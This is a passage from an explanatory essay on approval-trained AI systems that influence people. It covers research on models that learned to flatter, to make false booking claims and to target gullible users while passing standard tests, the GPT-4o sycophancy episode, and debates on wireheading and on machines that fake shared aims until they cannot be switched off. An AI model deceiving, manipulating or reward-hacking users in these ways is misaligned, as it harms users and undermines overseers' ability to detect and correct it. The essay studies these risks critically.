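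People often judge things better in hindsight, which makes final reward sound reasonable. The paper's introduction illustrates the problem with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If designers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and be satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request.

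Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary learning from human ratings resembles final reward. A chatbot writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token counts as a step, the rater's view of the answer shifts a little as they read. The rater then compares complete answers, judging each from the state of mind it has left them in. The procedure doesn't record what they would have thought of the answer before it influenced them, or what they would think if they knew what it left out. Flattery, an authoritative tone and omitted facts can all raise the score. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as a way to understand *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

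The comparison is loose, and the paper acknowledges that treating each token as a change in someone's preferences stretches the idea. It also assumes that raters start each answer in the same state. If a step is a whole turn of conversation, the same training looks more like myopic reward, because it usually optimizes only the next reply. In both versions, the training rewards influence over the rater, who may never meet the users. That influence need last only until the rater has chosen, which is far from lifelong conditioning.

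Other arrangements would come closer. If users gave one rating at the end of a long conversation, training on it would resemble final reward, and early replies could raise that rating by preparing the user to like later ones. If users rated every reply and training maximized the total, it would resemble real-time reward, as in Bob's case.

### How far ahead the system looks

Bob's example depends on the horizon, and the paper's Theorem 1 shows the same dependence in a broader class of cases. The theorem assumes a person with exactly two possible cognitive states, old and new, who starts in the old one. There are finitely many situations and actions, and nothing happens by chance. In some situation the system can reach, a particular action permanently moves the person to the new state.

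Let r̄ be the average real-time score per step in the long run, that is, the total over h steps divided by h as h grows without limit. Let r̄_new be the average that some policy achieves from just after the change, and r̄_old the best average that any policy can achieve without ever causing the change. The theorem states that if

r̄_new − r̄_old > ε

for some positive ε, then with a long enough horizon every best policy for real-time reward causes the change.

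The proof uses a policy that takes the shortest route to the point where the change is possible, causes it, and then does whatever scores well with the changed person. Getting there may lower the score a great deal, but only once. The advantage afterwards keeps growing with the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

The official's calculation works the same way if people's wants have to be met every year. Changing someone costs *a* once and then *b* a year, while meeting the old want costs *c* a year. Changing them is therefore cheaper over H years whenever *a* < (*c* − *b*)H. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 40, even a conversion costing 1,000 becomes cheaper in the twenty-ninth year. The Deltas' two hundred lessons correspond to *a*, because the state gives them once and their effect lasts a lifetime.

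The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who goes back to normal when the system stops pushing him. Pushing him scores higher because the system can keep doing it. The theorem also doesn't specify how long is long enough, and it applies only when the system can score higher with the changed person than it could by serving the original person as well as possible.

A short horizon works against some kinds of influence, though not necessarily all. If changing someone's mind takes twenty steps, training that looks ten steps ahead can't reward it. Where influence takes less time but lowers reward at first, as with Bob, a short horizon may leave too little time to make up for it.

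But a short horizon also leaves out the later harm from influence. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trusting user gives clickbait a score of 12 and a solid news story 10, while a disillusioned user gives everything 3. A system that plans one step ahead always picks the clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait scores 12 + 3 + 3 = 18, while three news stories score 30. The longer horizon favors keeping the user's trust, but it doesn't remove clickbait altogether. If scoring stops after three steps, the best plan is two news stories and then clickbait, for a total of 32. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

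Lengthening the horizon can in turn make slower strategies worthwhile, such as gradually getting a user addicted. Some influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In an artificial example in the appendix, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. Influence scores higher only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. If designers tested only a very short horizon and a very long one, they would conclude that the system had no incentive to influence people.

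It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. By 2016 YouTube was choosing each recommendation by how much it was expected to add to the viewer's watch time in that session. The system picks one video at a time, but its engineers train a model to predict session time, use it to choose videos, retrain it on what viewers do, and repeat. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop moves the system toward the policy that long-horizon training would find, provided the predictions are accurate enough. In practice viewers' habits change, predictions are poor, and companies filter and reorder the results, so nobody knows how close real systems get to that policy.

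In his claim about social media, Russell blamed reinforcement learning, a kind of training that can reward a plan over many steps. But according to the 2024 paper, most recommender systems in use optimized only for the next response. The retraining loop may give them longer horizons than their design suggests. According to the paper, whether real recommender systems have found harmful long-term ways of influencing people is still an empirical question. Russell's account is plausible, but he stated it with more confidence than this evidence supports.

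### What it takes for a system to drift toward changing people

The influence that most resembles the World State's, which changes people so that they are easier to please from then on, depends on several conditions at once:

- The person's later judgments have to count. If designers scored everything by the original Bob's preferences, converting him would earn −100 at every step. That could also hold him to opinions he would otherwise have outgrown.
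- The system has to be able to influence people. If none of its actions changes anyone, it can raise a given person's score only by serving them better, although it might still raise its average by attracting people who are already easy to please.
- Changing people has to cost less than supplying what they want, counting any score lost along the way. Where good service is cheap, good service wins. More capable systems could tip the balance either way, since they might be better at building houses and also better at persuasion. Limits on what the system may spend or build make supply more expensive and so favour persuasion.
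- The horizon has to be long enough to recover the cost of the influence. If it is too short, slow and expensive kinds of influence stop paying, but clickbait and flattery still pay at once. A longer horizon helps only if the influence eventually does damage that appears in the score. Disillusioned users click less, whereas citizens on soma go on reporting that they are happy.
- Training has to find the influence. An influence incentive is a fact about the best policies, and real training usually stops short of the best. It may never try the sequence of actions that would change someone. The paper's examples are small and invented, with scores chosen to be plausible, so they prove that these failures are possible without showing how often trained systems run into them.

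## What training on people's approval has produced

Carroll and colleagues proved that a system scored on people's satisfaction could raise its score by changing them. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether trained systems actually do this, using simulated users, chat records and month-long trials.

Their results cover three different outcomes. Suppose a business owner shows a chatbot a weak plan. If the chatbot praises the plan and the owner enjoys the praise without believing it, that is flattery. If the owner comes to think the plan is good, the chatbot has changed a belief. If the owner stops caring whether the business works and comes back for the praise, the chatbot has changed what the owner wants. All three could raise the chatbot's rating, but only the last is what Huxley described. An owner who wrongly believes the plan is good still wants the business to work, and so would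 care about the truth if told.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Companies usually train chatbots on the judgments of paid raters. Training on ordinary users' ratings is tempting because they are free and track what keeps customers happy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user ratings might do.

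They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round the model replied to simulated users, and a second language model decided what feedback those users would give. A training algorithm then made the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, and the altered model went into the next round. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers used four settings:

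| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge towards something harmful, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which the model's booking tool failed to make | Claim that the booking had gone through, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
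| Politics | A question that revealed a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In the therapy and politics settings, the model was flattering users, since they already had the urge or the opinion. In the booking setting, it created false beliefs. The advice setting comes closest to changing what users want, because they arrive undecided and leave having made a choice. But the simulation assumed that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

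Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a gullible group, who rewarded it, and an independent group, who didn't. When only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users to take drugs and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Invented figures can show why. Suppose 98 out of 100 users give one point for honest advice and nothing for encouragement, while the other two, who are gullible, do the reverse. A model that is honest with everyone earns 98 points, and one that encourages everyone earns 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn 100, but only by treating the gullible users badly. The real model told them apart using the background that came with each user, even when that background didn't describe anyone as gullible.

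The World State's Controllers make nearly everyone easy to please, whereas this model found the people who already were. The model's method takes less effort because it doesn't have to change anyone's wants, and it is hard to notice from outside. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the models often scored no worse than before training. When 2% of users were gullible, the difference in scores disappeared.

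Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

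No real people took part in the experiment, and the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had prompted the model to play them that way. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough. This is a good reply for the therapy setting, since it is easy to believe that one person in fifty sometimes rewards the wrong advice. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings produced models that misled real raters about whether factual and coding answers were right, though these were fairly low-stakes matters.

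The same harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All of these are small models from 2024. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse. In theory, training over longer conversations should do so too, but harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly when they trained over conversations of up to ten exchanges. They attribute this to unstable training, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested.

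### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, the effects of a similar training signal reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered users conspicuously. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes to the model. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

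A small change in the weight given to user ratings can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. In an invented example, the honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3, but if they count for four-tenths, the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.8.

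Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on automated tests, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive results and released it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's accounts don't include measurements of how the update affected users, so the episode is evidence only that the model flattered them. The update may have changed some users' beliefs, but a few days seems too short to have lastingly changed what many people wanted.

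The speed of the correction is evidence against the idea that companies will always follow their satisfaction measures. OpenAI abandoned a model that its test users had preferred. It also promised to block future releases over this kind of behaviour even when user tests look good, relying on testers' judgment if necessary.

However, the correction depended on people noticing the flattery and disliking it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI thanks the people who spoke up. If an update had slowly changed users so that they were content with it, it would have done just as well in user tests and drawn fewer complaints. The main doubts would have come from the testers, whom OpenAI had overruled.

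The online essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also criticizes the remedy, objecting that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. OpenAI did say it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but less with influence that leaves them permanently satisfied.

### What a rating can and cannot detect

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Other versions of Claude read and classified the conversations so that no person had to.

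The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's life in one of three ways. The user might come to believe something false, let the chatbot make a moral judgment for them, or let it choose an action that ought to express their own values. The researchers rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users when to send them.

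Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels and found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

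The researchers also looked for signs that potential distortion had become actual. They found that users had visibly adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message the next day may never go back to the chatbot to mention it.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. But where distortion had visibly happened, users who had acted against their own values or taken on moral judgments that weren't theirs gave ratings well below average, while users who had taken on false beliefs still gave ratings above it.

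The split matters because the person rating the chatbot is the person it has influenced. Someone who sends a message written by Claude and then thinks "it wasn't me" still has the values they had before, so they can see what went wrong and rate the conversation poorly. Someone whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy judges the conversation by their new beliefs and thanks Claude for showing them the truth. Parfit's addict and Huxley's Beta differ in the same way. Training on these ratings would discourage the first kind of influence and encourage the second.

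Part of the split comes from the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. They identified false beliefs partly by expressions of gratitude, which naturally go with good ratings. So we can't tell from the figures how people in general rate conversations that mislead them, but the figures do show that ratings reflect the harms people notice, which is what matters for training.

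These results concern changed beliefs and borrowed judgments. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they couldn't track how people's wants changed from month to month. Changed wants would probably affect ratings the same way false beliefs do, because a person who has come to want something new has no reason to complain about getting it, but nobody has measured this.

Companies also don't usually train on raw thumbs-up ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, such as ones that settle a moral question for the user. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and selected the one that a standard preference model, the kind that stands in for human judgment during training, scored highest. Selecting replies this way didn't raise the share of disempowering ones much, which is mildly reassuring, but it didn't lower it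 much either.

In the rated interactions, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may encourage distortion, users may have become more willing to confide, or a different group of people may now be leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

### Flattery that people mistake for honesty

Unlike records of conversations, experiments can show what users would have thought without the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments.

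The researchers first measured how common flattery was in eleven widely used models. One of their sources was a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants then answered questions on a seven-point scale.

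After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends, than people who had talked to the critical one. They still rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

This is good evidence that people's beliefs about their own conduct changed. It also shows why training on approval would favour the flattering version, although nobody in the experiment trained a model on the ratings. The effect sizes are hard to interpret because the critical chatbot was told to condemn what users had done, so the gap between the two groups combines the effects of flattery and condemnation. A comparison with a neutral adviser might give a smaller gap. Participants also answered right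 after the conversation, and people often feel differently about a quarrel a week later.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded study in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility.

Participants described the chatbot as fair or objective about equally often, whichever version they had used. This suggests how people come to believe flattery. They can easily discount a friend's praise, but they tend to treat a computer's praise as a measurement. The influence may also be covert in Colburn's sense, working only as long as people don't know about it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring flattering chatbots if the flattery were visible to them. If so, this influence is more fragile than the World State's conditioning, which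 keeps working even after the Director explains it.

The participants who said they would return probably still wanted a useful opinion about a quarrel, as they had at the start, but they were mistaken about where to get one.

### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

The best evidence that AI can change what people want comes from trials of chatbots as companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people talk for weeks to an AI that behaves like a friend.

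To control how friendly the chatbot was, the researchers found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that went with joking, claiming to have feelings, and showing personal interest in the user. They could add or subtract this pattern in varying amounts, which they call λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm). This let them vary friendliness in steps, as a drug trial varies the dose.

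Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an AI model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4 points, because people found the friendlier versions slightly less engaging over time and the colder ones more so. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have vanished after about twelve more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

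Meanwhile, signs of wanting increased. Users of the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the difference widened over the month. At the end of the month, they were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future, after adjusting for their initial interest. Among people who had one conversation, the friendlier versions made no detectable difference to this interest a month later.

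Nearly a quarter of the participants liked the chatbot less over time but were increasingly sad to leave it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency. The researchers estimate that one extra person develops the pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discuss emotional matters with it, they estimate one extra person for every 11.

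The trial therefore shows a change in what people say they want, one that suits the supplier because chatbot companionship is cheap to provide. Huxley's planners similarly conditioned people to love country sports so that they would spend money on equipment and transport.

The resemblance to the World State is weaker in other respects. Its citizens like what they want, whereas these users liked their companions less over the weeks. That is closer to Parfit's drug, which creates a craving without any pleasure, and it is a poor way to keep a population content. Long-term ratings would partly reflect the decline, so designers who looked beyond the first session would have less reason to build the friendliest version, though they would still have some, since that version remained ahead at the end of the month.

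People also seem to have come to want AI company in addition to what they already wanted, not in place of it. Kirk and colleagues asked about loneliness and social connections before and after the trial, and the friendly versions made no detectable difference to either, or to emotional health. In a fully Huxleyan result, people would no longer have minded being without friends. These scales might not detect a reduced need for company, but nothing in the results suggests one.

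Six points out of 100 is a small change, and it reflects only what people said they intended to do. The trial included one test of behaviour, in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent did so, but the share was not significantly higher for friendly versions than for cold ones. The trial also did not measure whether the new interest in companions lasted after the daily conversations stopped.

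The researchers made the friendly versions deliberately, so approval training didn't produce these either. The link to training is inferred from the first-session results, since companies usually collect preferences from single interactions, where friendliness looks best. Kirk and colleagues also found that models became friendlier each year from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model was at about λ = 0.28, while attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at about 0.5. The trend fits the idea that approval training is making models more companionable, but companies may also have made them friendlier deliberately.

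### How far AI can move people

Any of this can go further only if AI systems can change people's minds, and in text conversations they now do so better than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their topics, done research, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000.

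In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. Real donations are stronger evidence than answers on a scale because giving costs money. The experiments are evidence about changed beliefs and single decisions, but a person can be talked into one donation without coming to care more about charity in general.

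The researchers attribute most of the AI's advantage to how much information it could supply and how quickly. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. If the information was accurate, this is closer to the government programme in Nussbaum's Indian village than to Huxley's sleep lessons. A system rewarded for approval might use the same ability to give less accurate information, as the booking assistant did.

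Social media feeds are the longest-running real test of systems that optimize people's reactions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023) replaced the usual ranking with chronological order. Users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not change significantly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third for about 23,000 users, and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

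These results don't fit well with Russell's claim that feeds raise clicks by gradually modifying people's preferences. The ranked feed clearly kept people on the platform longer, but removing it didn't change their politics. The simplest explanation is that the feed was good at finding posts people already wanted to see.

A later experiment did find an effect, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). It used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days. Moving hostile political posts up or down shifted people's warmth towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The change was small, but it happened quickly and came from moving one narrow kind of post.

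Russell could also reply that the Facebook and Instagram users had spent years with ranked feeds before the experiments began. If the feeds had already changed them, three months without ranking might not have been enough to change them back. The experiments mostly measured political opinions, which adults hold fairly firmly and which a feed uses only to predict clicks. If a feed did shape people in ways that increased clicks, changing how they wanted to spend an evening would be more effective than changing their politics, and neither Meta experiment was designed to measure that kind of change.

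## Where the optimization would end: contented people, stimulated brains or no people

The chatbots and feeds described so far had little power over anyone. Users could close the window, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. A far more powerful system could still be scored on how happy people seemed. Huxley's citizens live in their own bodies, hold jobs and say they are happy when asked, but such a system might not leave people even that much.

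### Hibbard's smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed giving intelligent machines an emotion instead of laws. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more capable ones, which would receive a positive reward when people were happy and a negative reward when they weren't. The more capable machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and act on those predictions.

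Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, quoted the proposal in a draft book chapter and asked whether it would end with a galaxy tiled with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard replied that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would read human expressions better than we do and not be fooled by such pictures. In an email to Hibbard and several mailing lists, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky answered that nobody gives the machine its code to review and reject if the results are silly: "The AI *is* the code." His machine would not be fooled if it filled the galaxy with pictures, because it is looking for whatever its recognizer scores highly, not for real smiles.

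In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It correctly sorted 100 photographs it had never seen, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

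Labelled examples can't settle every case because so many rules fit them. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. There are 2^N ways to sort them into smiles and everything else, and *n* labelled examples still leave 2^(N−n) of those. Which of these the machine learns depends on how it generalizes. A weak machine can't manufacture molecular faces, so nobody has reason to tell it that they don't count as smiles. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes how the machine would at first make real people smile, and everyone would conclude that the method worked.

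Hibbard was probably right that a capable machine could tell a person from a picture of one. But Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the recognizer is perfect. While the machine is weak, it can produce human smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it could wire people's faces "into a permanent smile" and start making copies.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that his 2001 plan might cause machines to alter humans so that they express more happiness. He counts this as a form of *wireheading*, which means raising pleasure or a reward signal directly, without the events that normally cause it. In his illustration, a machine earns rewards by helping a man with his work, then operates on the man's brain, after which it gets the reward whether or not it helps him.

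### Bostrom's wishes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls such results *perverse instantiation*, meaning that a machine achieves its goal as stated but in a way that defeats what people meant by it. A summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies goes through his examples. Programmers tell a machine to make us smile, and it paralyses our facial muscles into permanent smiles. If they forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make us happy instead, it implants electrodes in our pleasure centres.

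Bostrom adds that the machine could go beyond electrodes by copying our minds onto computers, making the copies ecstatic, recording about a minute of the experience and replaying this "bliss loop" forever. If the copies count as us, the loop would give us far more pleasure than electrodes could give a living brain.

The programmers' wishes improve, since happiness is much closer than smiling to what they care about. But the results get further from ordinary life, because each correction rules out one method and leaves the machine to find another. Some hedonists might accept the bliss loop as good for people, but the programmers in the example clearly weren't asking for it.

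The idea is much older than Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group, traces it to genies and King Midas, and traces its use in stories about AI to Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947). In that story, robots built to guard people from harm forbid nearly everything that makes life interesting. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy, and the patients wake up content.

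A machine might also leave people out. Bostrom points out that if its goal is to maximize its own reward signal, it could seize the circuit that delivers the signal and fix it at the maximum. It would then have a use for resources, to protect the signal, but no use for happy people. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses a related argument by the researchers Ring and Orseau that capable agents will alter their own observations to raise their scores, whatever is happening in the world. Hibbard proposes scoring the state of the world as the machine's model represents it, instead of the machine's raw observations. This requires some assumptions about the world, but he thinks it should work for machines that act in the physical world. The machine's score would then depend on what happens outside it, which in Hibbard's original plan was the expression on people's faces.

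### What has to hold for the result to be Huxley's world

A machine that looks for the highest-scoring outcome can only gain from having more outcomes to choose from. If every outcome in set A is also in set B, then

max(score over A) ≤ max(score over B).

A constraint, such as a requirement that people stay alive, rules out some outcomes. The optimizer would therefore choose Huxley's world only if the constraints ruled out everything that scores higher.

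Suppose the machine has a million units of resources a year and its score is the number of smiling faces. Supporting a person in the style of the World State, with travel, games and soma, takes 1,000 units, so the machine can support 1,000 smiling citizens. Feeding a person who lies still with electrodes in their brain takes 50 units, so it can support 20,000 people that way. If a molecular face takes a thousandth of a unit, it can make a billion. These figures are invented, but the real amounts would probably fall in the same order.

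The table lists the endpoints by what the objective requires. Each row keeps the requirements of the rows above it.

| Requirement added | Where a strong optimizer might end |
|---|---|
| The machine's reward signal is high | The machine sets the signal itself |
| Something in the world looks happy | Molecular smiling faces |
| Something feels happy | A recorded moment of bliss, replayed on computers |
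| People stay alive in their own bodies | Electrodes in living brains |
| They stay recognizably human and can rate their lives | Easy wants and mild drugs, with machines doing the work |
| They keep working | Something like the World State |
| Nobody fits their wants to the supply | People get more of what they wanted anyway |

The World State, one row from the bottom of the table, is a near miss. An optimizer would get there only if its designers had secured nearly everything people care about and failed only to protect people's wants from being reshaped. A designer who simply told a powerful machine to maximize happiness should expect an outcome much higher in the table.

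Even the requirement that people stay alive is easy to get wrong. Suppose nine people rate their lives at 0.8 and one rates hers at 0.2, so the average is 0.74. If she dies and the machine stops counting her, the average rises to 0.8. In his slides *What is This Thing Called Love?*, Hibbard specified that the reward should not be a single average and should "not reinforce killing unhappy people". In the later book he counts a dead person as zero, so her death would lower the average to 0.72. He also fixes the list of people at those alive now, so the machine gains nothing by creating people who are easier to please. To remove the incentive to alter people, he scores the future by people's present values, but this has its own difficulties. The World State mostly follows the first rule, though Mond mentions a lethal chamber. It breaks the other two by growing people in bottles to be content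 with the lives planned for them.

Mond's factories run on Epsilons, but a machine that could run them itself would have no economic reason to keep people working. It might do so because work kept them content, as the unrest in Ireland suggests it could, but if the machine were free to use drugs or electrodes, it could prevent unrest more easily that way.

Current systems need people to rate them, which gives some protection against ending with stimulated brains or no people. Clicks, subscriptions and thumbs-up ratings come from people who are awake and choose to return, and a user in permanent bliss wouldn't provide them. Training on approval therefore pushes towards something more like Huxley's world than Bostrom's electrodes, although nobody chose approval as a signal for that reason. The protection lasts only until the system can produce ratings without people. Yudkowsky made a similar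 point about Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which people's agreement would help to define happiness. He thought the machine would end up making copies of things that resembled programmers and said "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

Careful designers may well produce a near miss. Killing people, wiring their faces and implanting electrodes are easy to picture and fairly easy to prohibit. Slow changes in taste are much harder to prohibit, because teaching, advertising and friendship also change what people want. So a designer who worked down the table would probably get stuck at about the second-last row.

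But Bostrom's programmers also worked carefully, and each time the machine found a method they hadn't thought of. If a machine is powerful enough and pursues its score without limit, the list of prohibitions is very unlikely to fail only at its last item. The Huxleyan outcome is more plausible for a system with limited power, or one that people keep correcting, because such a system may never be able to do anything worse to people than change what they like.

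### Would the machine see that nobody meant this?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, rejects nearly all of these scenarios. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus remarked that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) argues that a machine that did this would be logically incoherent. In an IEET essay, he calls the smiling-face scenario the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and says that a brief examination is enough to refute it.

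Loosemore's argument in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* starts from how much the machine would have to understand. To put everyone on a drip against their will, it would have to defeat every human attempt to stop it, which takes an excellent understanding of people and their intentions. It must then also know that "make people happy" was shorthand written by fallible programmers, and that people are horrified by the drip. A sensible system whose conclusion conflicted with so much of what it knew would suspect an error in its reasoning. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its reasoning as infallible, and a machine with that flaw would make such bad mistakes elsewhere that it could hardly become powerful. Loosemore suggests that it would more likely notice the incoherence and change itself to be "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

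Bostrom answers that the machine may well understand that we didn't mean this, but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would care what they meant only when that was useful, for instance so that it could pretend to share their aim until nobody could switch it off. Similarly, people who learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children don't conclude that using contraception is a mistake.

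This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. "People hate the drip" and "the drip gets the highest score" can both be true, so the machine has no contradiction to detect. In a preface he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies ever having argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand. He says the problem is getting it to want them.

However, this answer assumes a machine whose fixed scoring rule is separate from its understanding. Loosemore has in mind a machine that interprets its goals with the same knowledge it uses for everything else. For such a machine, a forced drip is a misreading of "make people happy", and more intelligence should make that misreading less likely. Each side is largely right about the machine it describes, so which side proves right depends on which kind engineers build.

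### What language models change

Language models are a mixture of the two. Before being trained to please users, they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about what people mean by happiness. A model asked whether people who ask to be happy want a compulsory dopamine drip will almost certainly answer no.

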